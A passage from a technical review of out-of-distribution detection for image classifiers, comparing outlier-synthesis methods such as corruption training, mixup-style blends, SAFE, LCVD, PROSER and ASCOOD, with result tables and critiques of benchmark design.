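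The effects of combining corruptions are also hard to explain. Adding pixelation and JPEG compression to elastic warping lowered the result by 19 points, while zoom blur, snow and frost, none of which exceeded 35% alone, reached 77% together. A developer without outliers could not have predicted this, so it is sensible to use all fifteen corruptions, as Techapanurak and colleagues recommend.

The average also hides a failure. These are the results for individual outlier sets, again for the Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100:

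| Outliers | TNR, ordinary | TNR, soft labels | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN scenes, resized | 22.86% | 98.44% | 75.45% | 99.63% |
| Tiny ImageNet, resized | 23.41% | 98.35% | 74.20% | 99.60% |
| House numbers | 22.02% | 96.68% | 78.87% | 99.21% |
| Food | 42.92% | 87.40% | 88.24% | 97.50% |
| CIFAR-10 | 22.42% | 14.37% | 78.82% | 72.16% |

The method did worse than no treatment on CIFAR-10, the near-OOD case, where the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 80.00% to 71.17%. Without CIFAR-10, the average true negative rate (TNR) would be 96.3%.

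Techapanurak and colleagues also tested a DenseNet, another common design, and its AUROC on the same pair also fell, from 77.86% to 74.46%. With CIFAR-10 as the training set and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, AUROC fell for both networks, though TNR rose by about six points. Outlier exposure raised the Wide ResNet's AUROC on that pair from 86.54% to 95.65%.

The network rejected 98% of Tiny ImageNet images but 14% of CIFAR-10 images. Both datasets consist of photographs of individual objects, so a network that had learned to detect unfamiliar objects should have rejected similar proportions of each. CIFAR-10 has the same source and format as CIFAR-100, whereas Tiny ImageNet differs in its fine detail, partly because of resizing artefacts. The network seems to have learned mainly to detect whether an image is of the usual quality.

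That would explain a lack of improvement on CIFAR-10, but not a decline. One possibility is that the network now also gives high outlier scores to poor photographs of known classes. Choi and Chung's detector did something similar, tending to score blurry or barely recognisable images highest among ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. If the worst ID images score higher, the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images has to rise, and the detector accepts clean pictures of novel objects more often.

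### Should a detector reject a blurry dog?

Researchers disagree about whether those high scores are a mistake. They distinguish a semantic shift, where the object belongs to a new class, from a covariate shift, where the class is known but the image looks different. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) argues that images with only a covariate shift should count as ID, because a classifier is supposed to generalise beyond its training images. On this view, a detector is wrong to reject a blurry image of a dog if dogs are a known class.

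*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026), by contrast, treats images as OOD when they are too degraded to contain enough information for a prediction. Rejecting them is safer because the classifier may still be confident about them. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) credits Averly and Chao with a third position, that an image is OOD for a given classifier if that classifier gets it wrong.

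The third position seems the most useful for deciding when to abstain. Soft labels are close to it, since they lower the target confidence as accuracy falls, but they use the average accuracy for a corruption, so a blurry image of a dog that the classifier could still classify correctly gets the same label as one it could not.

Existing detectors handle this distinction badly. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) set the thresholds of seven detectors so that each rejected 75% of images from new classes. At those thresholds, all seven rejected correctly classified images much more often when the images had a covariate shift. Training against corrupted copies could easily make this worse. Techapanurak and colleagues report accuracy only for clean images, which doesn't measure how often their method rejects mildly blurred images that it could have classified correctly.

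Corruptions can also help at test time, without being used as outliers in training. In *What If the Input is Expanded in OOD Detection?*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) corrupt the test image and average the network's confidence over the original and corrupted versions. Suppose a hard photograph of a dog and a photograph of a teapot both get a confidence of 0.60. After corruption, the dog might get 0.50 and the teapot 0.30, so their averages are 0.55 and 0.45. The researchers observed this larger drop for novel objects on ImageNet. They suggest that confidence in a novel object often rests on fine detail, which corruption destroys, while a known object keeps its broad shape.

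Adding the averaging to an existing detector for ImageNet reduced FPR95 from 28.95% to 14.04% on photographs of plants and animals, and from 40.21% to 25.77% on scenes. Using only the corrupted version gave worse results than using only the original. The useful information was in how much the confidence changed between the two, which can be measured without retraining the classifier.

### Slightly perturbed objects as outliers

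An object detector draws a box around each object in a picture and names the object. *SAFE* (Wilson, Fischer and colleagues, 2022), titled *Noisy Inliers Make Great Outliers* in an early version, protects accuracy in a different way. It leaves a trained detector unchanged and trains a small separate network to judge the detector's boxes.

For each box, the small network receives features from four layers of the object detector. It learns to separate the features of clean training images from those of slightly perturbed copies. The perturbation is:

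x′ = x + ε × sign(∇J)

J is the object detector's loss, and ∇J is its gradient with respect to the pixels. Every pixel value changes by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction increases the loss. A person would still easily recognise the object, so these copies are outliers only in their effect on the network.

The choice of layers exploits that effect. All four follow a residual connection, which adds a block's input to its output and so helps preserve differences between images. They also use batch normalisation, which rescales features using averages from the training data and can produce unusually large values for unfamiliar images. If perturbed copies and novel objects affect these layers in similar ways, a network that recognises one should also recognise the other.

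The table compares SAFE with VOS, which retrains the object detector using artificial outliers from its feature space. VOC contains everyday objects and BDD contains driving scenes, and both methods used the same underlying network:

| Known objects, source of novel ones | FPR95, VOS | FPR95, SAFE | AUROC, VOS | AUROC, SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, OpenImages | 51.33% | 20.06% | 85.23% | 92.28% |
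| VOC, COCO | 47.53% | 47.40% | 88.70% | 80.30% |
| BDD, OpenImages | 35.54% | 16.04% | 88.52% | 94.64% |
| BDD, COCO | 44.27% | 32.56% | 86.87% | 88.96% |

SAFE was clearly better in three of the four cases. In the other, it had the same FPR95 and a much lower AUROC.

The choice of features mattered at least as much as the perturbed copies. With VOC and OpenImages, the four chosen layers gave an FPR95 of 20.06%, compared with 26.73% for all sixty layers and 66.10% for sixteen picked at random. Techapanurak and colleagues had also tried perturbations of this general kind in their first experiment and found them much less useful than ordinary corruptions, but they trained the whole classifier on them. A classifier that can change its own features can learn to pick out the perturbation, whereas SAFE's small network has to work with features that the object detector learned for another purpose.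 That may explain the difference, though no experiment has compared the two approaches directly.

The perturbation strength, ε, also mattered. When ε was too small, the small network could not tell the copies from the originals, and when it was too large, the perturbation destroyed too much of the image. Values between 4 and 8 worked well with this network for every combination of datasets. But Wilson and colleagues used 1 for a second network, so the right strength depends on the model.

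The object detector is unchanged, so it finds and names objects exactly as well as before. The system can still reject too many of them, because the small network has learned to flag known objects after a slight disturbance, and camera noise might resemble that disturbance.

The size of SAFE's advantage is uncertain because the benchmark assumes that its outlier images contain no known objects, and so counts every box in them as a mistake. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) found people and dining tables, both VOC classes, in these images. A method is therefore penalized for accepting a correctly labelled person as in-distribution.

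The scores also exclude objects that never get a box. When trained on driving scenes, the standard object detector drew no boxes in 59% of the OpenImages pictures and 45% of the COCO pictures. SAFE's low FPR95 on these sets therefore covers only the novel objects that the object detector had misclassified as one of its training classes.

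## Is a blend of training images an outlier?

When a photograph of a dog is blended with one of a cat, both animals may still be recognisable, but no real scene looks like the result. The blend isn't degraded in the way a blurry photograph of a dog is. Researchers disagree about what a classifier should learn from such blends.

Mixup averages the labels of two training images in the same proportion as their pixels:

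blend = r × x₁ + (1 − r) × x₂

label = r × y₁ + (1 − r) × y₂

Here r is the mixing ratio, and each label y is a list of class probabilities with a 1 for the correct class. The training program draws r at random, usually from a Beta(α, α) distribution. With α = 1, every ratio is equally likely. Smaller values of α make it more likely that one image dominates, and larger values make even blends more likely. CutMix weights the two labels by the area each image occupies, so a 16-by-16 patch of truck on a 32-by-32 picture of a dog gives a label of 0.75 "dog" and 0.25 "truck".

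Ordinary mixup and CutMix aim to improve accuracy, so they use blends as extra examples of the known classes. Several OOD detection methods use similar blends as outliers. For an even blend of a cat and a dog, a ten-class network could have any of these targets:

| Method | "Cat" | "Dog" | Each other class | "None of these" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mixup | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | no such output |
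| Uniform target | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | no such output |
| Reject class | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "Not a cat" | 0 | unspecified | unspecified | no such output |

Even ordinary mixup trains the network to be less confident about this blend than about a clean photograph, because the blend's highest target probability is 0.5. The disagreement is over whether the blend should still count as evidence for "cat" and "dog".

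The related method in *Mixture Outlier Exposure* (Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues, 2021) blends training images with real outliers, so it falls outside this comparison.

### A 1 and a 5 can make an 8

Both uses of blends can fail when a blend happens to look like a real image. Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018), in *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*, give an example with handwritten digits. Averaging a 1 and a 5 can produce a picture that looks like an 8. Mixup labels it half "1" and half "5", but the training set contains very similar pictures labeled "8". They call this conflict manifold intrusion, where the manifold is the set of all valid images.

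Guo and colleagues also prove that intrusion creates a contradiction. Mixup trains the network to behave linearly between two images, so its output for a blend should be the same blend of its outputs for the two images. But a valid image has only one correct class. If an equal blend of a 1 and a 5 is a valid 8, the linear rule requires probabilities of 0.5 for "1" and "5", while the original training data require a probability of 1 for "8". No network can meet both requirements, so a network trained with mixup fits the training data less well. On a reduced version of CIFAR-100 with a fifth of the images, training with mixup and a badly chosen α gave worse results than training without mixup. They suspect that intrusion causes much of this harm.

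Calling the blend an outlier doesn't remove the contradiction. Suppose that real 8s and blends of a 1 and a 5 are equally common at the same image and have equal weight in the loss. The best possible output then depends on the blend's label:

| Label for the blend | Best probability for "8" | Where the rest goes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mixup | 0.50 | 0.25 each to "1" and "5" |
| Uniform target | 0.55 | 0.05 to each other digit |
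| Reject class | 0.50 | 0.50 to "none of these" |
| "Not a 1" or "not a 5" | 1.00 | nothing left |

The last label causes no conflict, because an 8 is neither a 1 nor a 5. Zhao and colleagues, who use labels of this kind, similarly argue that it is easier to name a class a blend doesn't belong to than to decide which class it does belong to.

The outlier label on a blend can still be wrong when one image dominates. A blend of 90% dog and 10% truck looks like a dog, so the label "not a dog" is false. CutMix has a similar problem when the rectangle it pastes into a dog photo contains only sky and covers only lawn, because the dog is intact and the main sign of tampering is a seam.

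Intrusion is probably rarer with photographs than with digits. Two digits on black backgrounds can combine into another plausible digit, but two photographs usually differ in background, lighting and viewpoint, so their average rarely looks like a single object.

### Averaging ten images

Zhao and colleagues prevent any one image from dominating by averaging ten. Their method is called LCVD, for "learning from cross-class vicinity distribution", and starts from an ordinary trained classifier:

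1. Take a training image, choose nine others at random and average all ten with equal weights.
2. Choose one of the classes in the blend at random and label the blend "not this class".
3. Fine-tune the classifier on batches that are half clean images and half blends. The clean images keep the usual loss, and the blends get the "not this class" penalty.

They averaged AUROC over eight outlier sets, using the top probability as the score:

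| Training set | Ordinary classifier | After LCVD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78.7% | 82.4% |
| House numbers | 92.7% | 95.8% |
| Mini-ImageNet (ten classes) | 75.1% | 78.6% |

LCVD also improved the results of five other scoring rules on all three training sets, so the gains don't depend on one score. Accuracy stayed close to the ordinary classifier's on CIFAR-10 and rose slightly on Mini-ImageNet.

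The CIFAR-10 figure, however, is hard to interpret because the eight outlier sets include collections of birds, dogs and pets, although "bird", "dog" and "cat" are all CIFAR-10 classes. The test therefore penalises a classifier for confidently recognising a dog. This may explain why LCVD scored 89.8% on CIFAR-100, usually a difficult set, but only about 81% on average on the other seven. The house-number result is better evidence because none of the eight collections consists of digits.

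Zhao and colleagues also varied the number of images in the blend from 1 to 20. With one image, the blend is an unaltered photograph, so the same photograph of a dog is labelled both "dog" and "not a dog" in training, and the model does best by assigning a probability of 0.5. Blends of five still resembled the original images. Detection improved as the number rose, with smaller gains towards 20, and they chose ten to limit computation.

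Averaging so many images also removes contrast. If the images are unrelated, the typical variation in a pixel's value falls by a factor of √10, to about a third, and the result looks like grey haze. A network could learn to reject such images for their low contrast. In a comparison on CIFAR-10, LCVD beat CSI by 2.9 points on house numbers, which tend to be smooth, but by only 0.9 points on CIFAR-100. This is weak evidence that the network relies partly on low contrast. Testing it on low-contrast photographs of known classes would be more direct.

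Zhao and colleagues wrongly argue that a blend of up to 1,000 images is very unlikely to contain every class. Their calculation assumes that, when the images are grouped by class, every combination of group sizes is equally likely, which isn't true of random draws. With ten equally common classes, a blend of 20 images contains all ten about a fifth of the time, and a blend of 100 almost always does. The error doesn't undermine the method, because forbidding every class equally often still pushes the network towards a uniform output.

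### The label matters less as the number of images grows

Zhao and colleagues tried four other labels for the ten-image blends, including ordinary class labels and random probabilities. Their "not this class" label did about 1% better. If that margin holds for all four, most of the benefit doesn't come from training the network to reject anything.

This may be because all ten images have the same weight, so the network can't tell which one supplied an ordinary class label. It does best by dividing the probability among the classes in the blend. When the ten images come from ten different classes, each class gets 0.1, which is the uniform target. Ordinary mixup, extended to ten equally weighted images, would give the same label. With two images, the highest probability in the label is 0.5 under mixup and 0.1 under the uniform target, so the choice of label matters much more.

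When Zhao and colleagues replaced the blends with rotated images and kept the "not this class" label, detection was worse than with either blends or pure noise, the other two inputs they compared. Their explanation is that a rotated dog is still essentially a dog. CSI avoids this problem because it gives rotated copies separate identities without training the network to label them "not dog".

The label matters most when a pseudo-outlier combines two images. *Mix-MaxEnt* blends images from different classes and trains the network to maximise the entropy of its output for the blend, which amounts to using the uniform target of outlier exposure. This is meant to create a barrier of high uncertainty between the classes, so that a novel image falling between them gets a low top probability. The method improved accuracy and gave more reliable uncertainty estimates on OOD images.

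### Blending inside the network

Zhou, Ye and Zhan (2021), in *Learning Placeholders for Open-Set Recognition*, avoid blending pixels because a blend of two classes may land near a third, in which case training the network to reject it harms recognition of the third class. Their method, PROSER, blends features instead. It runs two images from different classes separately through the early layers, averages their features at a middle layer, passes the result through the remaining layers and labels it as an extra "unknown" class.

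Mixing two images at a given ratio always produces the same pixel blend, but the feature blend changes as the network learns. Training can therefore reduce intrusion, though not rule it out, by shifting the features so that, for example, the midpoint between "1" and "5" no longer falls among the 8s.

PROSER's other component uses unblended training images. It teaches the model to rank "unknown" second for each image, behind the correct class. A picture of a dog might get 0.90 for "dog", 0.06 for "unknown" and less for every other class. To train this ranking, the program removes the "dog" output and treats "unknown" as the correct answer among the rest. A novel image belongs to no known class, so the hope is that "unknown" ranks first.

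Zhou and colleagues tested the method by treating some classes of a dataset as known and the rest as unknown:

| Dataset | Known / unknown classes | Top probability | Best earlier method | PROSER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 6 / 4 | 88.6% | 93.5% | 94.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 / 4 | 67.7% | 83.1% | 89.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 20 / 180 | 57.7% | 64.7% | 69.3% |

The figures are AUROCs. Accuracy on the known classes barely changed, falling from 92.8% to 92.6% on CIFAR-10. The 21-point improvement over the top-probability baseline on CIFAR-10 probably overstates the method's benefit, because Zhou and colleagues took the baseline figures from earlier papers, which may have trained their networks differently.

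Blending also accounts for only part of the gain. In a separate test with 15 known CIFAR-100 classes, feature blends and the second-place rule each helped alone, and combining them worked best. Using several "unknown" outputs was also better than using one. But Esmaeilpour and colleagues, who gave rotated copies their own classes, found that the number of spare outputs made almost no difference.

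### Choosing a similar partner

Two random images often come from very different classes, such as a frog and a truck, and an even blend of them may be easy to reject. In *OOD Aware Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Seifi, Olmeda Reino and colleagues make harder blends. Their method mixes each image's feature vector with the most similar vector from a different class, then trains the network to push the mixture away from the features of all the training images. Their example is a model trained on pedestrians and vehicles but not motorcyclists, whose features may lie between the two.

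Their tests include the same kind of contrastive network without outliers, which helps isolate the effect of the blends. They also trained a version with real outliers, photographs from the Describable Textures Dataset. These are averages over ten test sets:

| Training set and measure | No outliers | Blended features | Real textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AUROC | 97.20% | 97.24% | 97.56% |
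| CIFAR-10, FPR95 | 14.49% | 13.52% | 12.01% |
| CIFAR-100, AUROC | 86.10% | 87.53% | 87.89% |
| CIFAR-100, FPR95 | 55.43% | 51.29% | 50.97% |

Blended features made almost no difference to AUROC on CIFAR-10 and gave a modest gain on CIFAR-100. Real textures did only slightly better, partly because the textures dataset is also one of the ten test sets. Without that test set, blended features and real textures tie at 87.8% on CIFAR-100 and differ by 0.1 points on CIFAR-10.

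The individual results don't clearly support the idea that blends stand in for objects between the known classes. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, AUROC rose from 92.30% to 93.15% on CIFAR-100 and fell from 99.39% to 98.46% on house numbers, as expected if the idea is right. But with CIFAR-100 as the training set, AUROC didn't improve on CIFAR-10, while it rose from 80.14% to 84.77% on textures, which are not halfway between two kinds of object. Seifi and colleagues suggest that pushing the blends away also makes each known class more compact. That could help with novel images anywhere outside the known classes.

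### Mixing features after adding fractals

Jung, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *ARES*, want outliers as far as possible from the training images, which is the opposite of what Seifi and colleagues aim for. Their method blends images twice, with different labels:

1. Mix each training image with a fractal, a computer-generated pattern with detail at every scale. The image keeps its class label.
2. Pass these mixed images through the network and blend their features in pairs.
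3. Fit a single bell-shaped distribution to all the blended features, and choose points with a low probability under it as outliers.
4. Train the network to give these points different scores from the images made in step 1.

ARES therefore counts an image blended with a fractal as in-distribution and gets its outliers by blending features. It also doesn't rely on training images alone, because the fractals come from outside the training set.

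With CIFAR-10 as the training set, ARES averaged an AUROC of 98.10% on five outlier sets. VOS, which also samples outliers from feature space but has no blending steps, scored 92.44%. All five sets are textures, house numbers or scenes, so the result is weak evidence of how well ARES detects novel objects that resemble the known classes.

Jung and colleagues then removed each step in turn and measured FPR95 on one of the scene datasets. The full method scored 6.00%, compared with 7.05% without feature blending and 11.25% without fractals. So fractals seem to matter much more than feature blending. The benefit of blending may be random variation, because the full method scored 6.12% and 4.80% on the same pair of datasets in the paper's other experiments.

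### What if the network learns "half cat, half dog"?

Ordinary mixup makes networks less overconfident, including on novel images and random noise. The softened labels matter here, since blending the images alone doesn't improve calibration as much. One might expect mixup to improve OOD detection too.

Training with mixup can make outlier detection worse. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a classifier trained with ordinary mixup had an average AUROC of 76.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 78.7% for one trained without it. On Mini-ImageNet, AUROC fell from 75.1% to 74.7%, and on house numbers it rose slightly, from 92.7% to 92.9%. Mixup also made the network better at classifying the known classes, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would miss the drops in AUROC.

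The likely reason is that mixup makes the network less confident about everything. Suppose an ordinary classifier gives a typical dog a top probability of 0.98 and a typical teapot 0.80. After mixup, these might fall to 0.75 and 0.70, which shrinks the gap between them from 0.18 to 0.05. If scores within each group vary as much as before, the two groups overlap more, which lowers AUROC.

Mixup's labels show how this can happen. With α = 1, the larger of the two mixing weights averages 0.75. In a dataset with ten equally common classes, a random partner has the same class one time in ten, so the largest value in the mixed label averages 0.775. Ordinary mixup has no separate loss for clean images, so nearly all training images are blends. A blend of 95% dog and 5% truck is hard to distinguish from a clean dog, so the network may give both slightly reduced confidence.

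A variant called RegMixup keeps the ordinary cross-entropy loss on clean images and adds the mixup loss as a second term:

loss = −log p(y) on a clean image + weight × mixup loss on a blend

The first term pushes confidence on an unblended image of a dog back towards 1, while the second still trains the network to split its probability between classes on a blended image. On ImageNet and both CIFAR datasets, using both terms improved accuracy and, in most cases, OOD detection compared with mixup alone.

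LCVD beat ordinary mixup by 5.9 points on CIFAR-10, but besides using different labels, it started from a network trained on clean images, and half of every later batch was clean. The label had a small effect in Zhao and colleagues' own tests, which suggests that some of LCVD's advantage comes from the clean images. Comparing the outlier labels with RegMixup, using the same blends and the same number of clean images, would show how much the labels contribute.

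### Which blends are worth rejecting?

Blends are also hard to detect when a network hasn't trained on them. Tack and colleagues tested CSI on interpolated CIFAR-10 images. The model trained on labelled CIFAR-10 separated them from ordinary images with an AUROC of only about 80%, which is in effect the OOD-ness of blending for that model. Its AUROCs on CIFAR-100 and house numbers were far higher.

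CSI had learned to separate upright images from rotated ones, and a blend of two upright photographs is still upright. If networks detect novelty mainly through missing features, as the familiarity hypothesis holds, a blend of a cat and a dog is also hard to detect because it contains familiar features from both. This makes blends hard cases for a detector trained on rotations, but it doesn't prove that they are good outliers to train on. A blend has too many cat and dog features, while a teapot lacks most of them, so a network could learn to reject conflicting evidence and still classify a teapot as a truck with high confidence because it looks a little like one.

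Whether a blend can reasonably be labelled an outlier depends on the mixing ratio. With two images, the label is most defensible near 50:50, because a blend that is mostly a dog is still a picture of a dog. Seifi and colleagues draw the ratio from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. About a third of these draws give one image more than 80% of the weight, including some that fall outside the range from 0 to 1. The resulting feature vectors may lie inside a known class, and pushing them away from it could work against the rest of the training. A soft label can handle uneven ratios better because it can approach the ordinary label as one image's share grows.

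Blending more images removes the risk that one dominates, but makes the result less like a photograph. Ten images seems reasonable for LCVD's averages, although Zhao and colleagues evaluated that number on the same kinds of outlier they used to test the method. For blends of two images, the evidence favours keeping a separate loss on clean images, whichever label the developer gives the blends.

Whether to blend images of the same class depends on where the blending happens. The midpoint between the features of two dog images probably lies among the features of other dogs, so a model trained to reject it would also learn to reject dogs. Zhou and colleagues therefore discard same-class pairs, and Seifi and colleagues always choose a partner from another class. For ordinary mixup, Guo and colleagues expect same-class pairs to reduce intrusion, because a blend of two dogs keeps the label "dog".

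Blending the pixels of two dog images produces the same ghostly outlines and reduced contrast as blending a dog with a truck. If training includes only mixed-class blends, labeled as outliers, the network can reject them by detecting the blending itself. A developer could also add same-class blends with their ordinary labels, so that blends appear among both the outliers and the in-distribution data. The network would then have to use what the two images show, but it would also become more likely to accept blends of known objects.

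## What changes if only the object is destroyed and the background is kept?

Rotating or blending a photograph changes nearly all of it, so a network can detect the alteration without recognising the object. Some methods damage only the object and keep the background. They target a weakness of classifiers, which often recognise an object by its surroundings.

The Waterbirds dataset isolates this weakness. It consists of cut-out photographs of birds pasted onto pictures of land or water, which a classifier must label "waterbird" or "landbird". Class and background have a correlation of about 0.9 in the training set, so a network can get most images right from the background alone. It may then classify a dog in a lake, or an empty lake, as a waterbird with high confidence. Training on an outlier that keeps the lake but not the bird, with a target of 0.5 for each class, directly penalises predicting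 the class from the background.

### The background cancels out

*Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) describes an older version of the idea, by Ren and colleagues, who perturbed training data so that the background survived and the meaning was lost. Their score is a ratio of two densities, the same ratio that determines the ideal output under outlier exposure. If an image x consists of a background B and an object S, the ratio is:

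p_in(x) / p_po(x) = [p_in(B) × p_in(S|B)] / [p_po(B) × p_po(S|B)]

The outliers have the same backgrounds as the training images, so p_in(B) equals p_po(B) and the two cancel, leaving only the object terms. The cancellation doesn't depend on Ren and colleagues' assumption that object and background are independent, which is false for Waterbirds.

A picture of an empty lake resembles these outliers and none of the training images, so its ideal output is uniform. If rotated birds were the only outliers, an upright empty lake would appear in neither the training images nor the outliers, and the loss would not constrain its output.

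A dog in a lake still appears in neither the in-distribution images nor the outliers. A network could meet every training target by checking for any intact object in front of the water, and it would then accept the dog as in-distribution. The outliers rule out confidence based on water alone, but they don't force the network to learn what a bird looks like.

### ASCOOD finds the bird with the network's own gradient

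Regmi, in *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*, presents a method called ASCOOD that needs no map of where the bird is. It makes and uses its outliers during training:

1. Pass a training image x through the current network and compute G, the gradient of the true class's logit with respect to the pixel values. G is large where a small change to a pixel would change the logit a lot.
2. Keep the largest entries of G by absolute value, usually the top 10%, and set the rest to zero. The result is G_inv.
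3. Make the outlier x′ = x + α × G_inv, where α sets the strength. Alternatively, shuffle the decisive pixels among themselves.
4. Train the network on x with its ordinary label and on x′ with a uniform target, weighted by λ.

Suppose an image has only four pixel values, with gradients of 3 and −2 on the bird and 0.1 and −0.1 on the water. Keeping the half of the gradients with the largest magnitudes and using α = 0.1 changes the bird values by +0.3 and −0.2 and leaves the water values unchanged. The logit for "waterbird" rises by about 0.1 × (3² + 2²) = 1.3.

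That rise is deliberate, since Regmi wants outliers that are hard to reject, with a damaged bird but a higher score for the bird's class. The two aims conflict because the calculation above is reliable only for small steps, and destroying a bird takes a large one.

### Some early outliers still show a bird

At the start of training, the gradient doesn't reliably locate the bird, so x′ may still show it intact. The same picture then has two targets for "waterbird", 1 from its label and 0.5 from the outlier term. With λ = 1, a predicted probability of 0.75 minimizes the combined loss, so the network becomes less confident on real waterbirds.

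Regmi compares the gradients of the two loss terms with respect to the logit of class k. The gradient is p_k − y_k for the labelled image, where y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise, and p′_k − 1/C for the outlier, where C is the number of classes. Early in training on a two-class problem, both images get a probability near 0.5 for the correct class, so the gradients are about −0.5 and 0, and the classification term dominates. If the network later gives both images 0.98, the gradients are −0.02 and 0.48. The outlier term is then 24 times as strong, which could disturb the classification the method needs to find the bird.

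The second formula is the derivative of the cross-entropy with a uniform target, as in outlier exposure, but the paper's loss uses the divergence in the opposite direction. The correct derivative is therefore p′_k × (log p′_k + H), where H is the entropy of the output. In the example, it is 0.08 instead of 0.48, so the outlier term still dominates, but by a factor of about four.

ASCOOD limits the imbalance partly by standardising the features before the last layer. For each image, it subtracts the mean of the m features, divides by their standard deviation and multiplies by a constant σ. Every feature vector then has length σ√(m − 1), which is 11.3 for σ = 0.5 and 512 features, so the network can't become more confident just by lengthening its vectors. Standardising the features raised AUROC from 90.2% to 91.9% on a dataset of cars and from 88.7% to 89.8% on aircraft.

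On Waterbirds, α also falls steadily from 300 to 30 during training. The large early steps damage the bird even if the gradient points to the wrong pixels, and the smaller later steps make harder outliers. This schedule gave an AUROC of 97.5%, compared with 96.4% when α was fixed at 300, 96.3% at 30, and 90.6% at 10.

The other settings also need tuning. On Waterbirds, AUROC was 90.2% with σ = 0.1, 97.5% with 0.5 and 80.3% with 2.5. The best λ ranged from 0.1 on Waterbirds to 5 on CIFAR-100, and setting it to 10 on the cars reduced detection to chance.

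### Large gains, some on favourable tests

The table gives AUROCs for an ordinary network and for ASCOOD with two ways of scoring. The ordinary network uses the top probability.

| Known classes | Novel images | Ordinary network | ASCOOD, top probability | ASCOOD, chosen score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Land and water without birds | 77.2% | 90.8% | 97.5% |
| CelebA faces, grey or other hair | Bald men | 82.5% | 83.3% | 86.5% |
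| 90 types of aircraft | 10 other types | 80.5% | – | 89.8% |
| 150 types of car | 46 other types | 87.1% | – | 91.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Digits, house numbers, scenes, textures | 91.1% | 97.8% | 98.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Same as for CIFAR-10 | 78.5% | 90.1% | 91.4% |

Regmi uses different scoring rules for different kinds of dataset, so the top-probability column shows the effect of training more cleanly. On CelebA, training contributed less than one point of the four-point gain. Accuracy on the known classes changed little, falling from 77.3% to 76.6% on CIFAR-100 and rising from 87.9% to 89.6% on aircraft.

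The Waterbirds test favours the method because its novel images are backgrounds without birds, which is what the pseudo-outliers imitate. Yoo and colleagues found that an alteration works best when it matches the anomaly, and here the two match closely. Tests of the same network on unrelated photographs are more informative, and they show that it learned more than to recognise backgrounds without birds. With the top probability as the score, the average AUROC over five such sets rose from 79.8% to 93.0%, and on photographs of plants it rose from 66.3% to 93.8%.

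Near-OOD detection improved as well. With CIFAR-10 as the training set and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, AUROC rose from 87.2% to 91.5%, about the same as the 91.2% scored by a network that also predicts rotations.

However, two rows of the table don't test object-destroying outliers. According to the supplement to *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*, the CelebA result comes from adding Gaussian noise to the whole image, and the CIFAR-10 result from shuffling randomly chosen pixels. For each dataset, the reported recipe is the one with the highest AUROC on the test outliers in the paper's comparisons. Regmi also tuned the scoring rules' settings on validation outliers. The training uses no outside images, but real outliers helped shape the reported system, a practice Yoo and colleagues criticise.

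On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with a hundred classes, ASCOOD has the highest AUROC in the main paper's comparison, at 94.0%. The supplement adds NPOS, which creates outliers in the network's feature space and scores higher, at 95.9%.

### Does it matter which pixels change?

The ablations compare several ways of making the outliers. These are AUROCs at the best strength tried for each method, on the bare backgrounds for Waterbirds, the bald men for CelebA and the held-out types for aircraft and cars:

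| Change to the image | Waterbirds | CelebA | Aircraft | Cars | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the gradient | 97.5% | 84.1% | 89.8% | 91.9% | 98.0% | 88.3% |
| Shuffle decisive pixels | 97.4% | 85.4% | 83.9% | 85.5% | 98.3% | 91.4% |
| Shuffle random pixels | 96.5% | 84.8% | – | – | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Shuffle all pixels | 89.3% | 81.7% | – | – | 97.8% | 89.9% |
| Add Gaussian noise | 91.7% | 86.5% | – | – | 98.1% | 88.3% |

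On Waterbirds, leaving most of the image intact improved detection far more than choosing which pixels to shuffle. Shuffling a random 5% of the pixels instead of all of them raised AUROC by 7.2 points, and choosing the decisive 5% added only 0.9 more. A bird with 5% of its pixels out of place is still easy to recognise, so the method can work without destroying the object. The choice of pixels matters more as more of them are shuffled. At 20%, AUROC was 96.2% with decisive pixels and 93.9% with random ones.

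For aircraft and cars, the direction of the change matters most. Subtracting the gradient gave an AUROC of only 83.6% on aircraft and 86.3% on cars, about as low as with shuffling. Damage to the object can't explain why adding the gradient works better, because both alter the same pixels by the same amount. The likely reason, which Regmi gives, is that adding the gradient raises the true class's logit, so the network learns not to be confident on inputs where it would otherwise be most confident.

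Using the whole gradient instead of the top 10% made results only about half a point worse on both datasets. Regmi points out that the gradient is larger on the object anyway. But the strength α is also only 0.1 here, compared with 300 to 30 on Waterbirds. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because gradients differ in size between networks, but the aircraft and cars are probably not visibly destroyed.

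Adding the gradient did worse on CIFAR-100 than shuffling every pixel. Regmi suggests this is because a classifier with 77% accuracy is too unreliable to identify the decisive pixels. Shuffling was also slightly better than the gradient at separating cars from unrelated photographs (99.6% against 98.8%), so shuffling's weakness on cars is specific to novel objects that closely resemble the known ones.

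### Taking outliers from the background itself

A developer can also leave the photograph intact and use the parts that contain no object as pseudo-outliers. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a grid of feature vectors, each corresponding to one region of the picture. Applying the classifier to each vector gives class probabilities for that region. In a photograph of a dog on a lawn, a region of fur might get a probability of 0.97 for "dog" and a region of grass 0.02.

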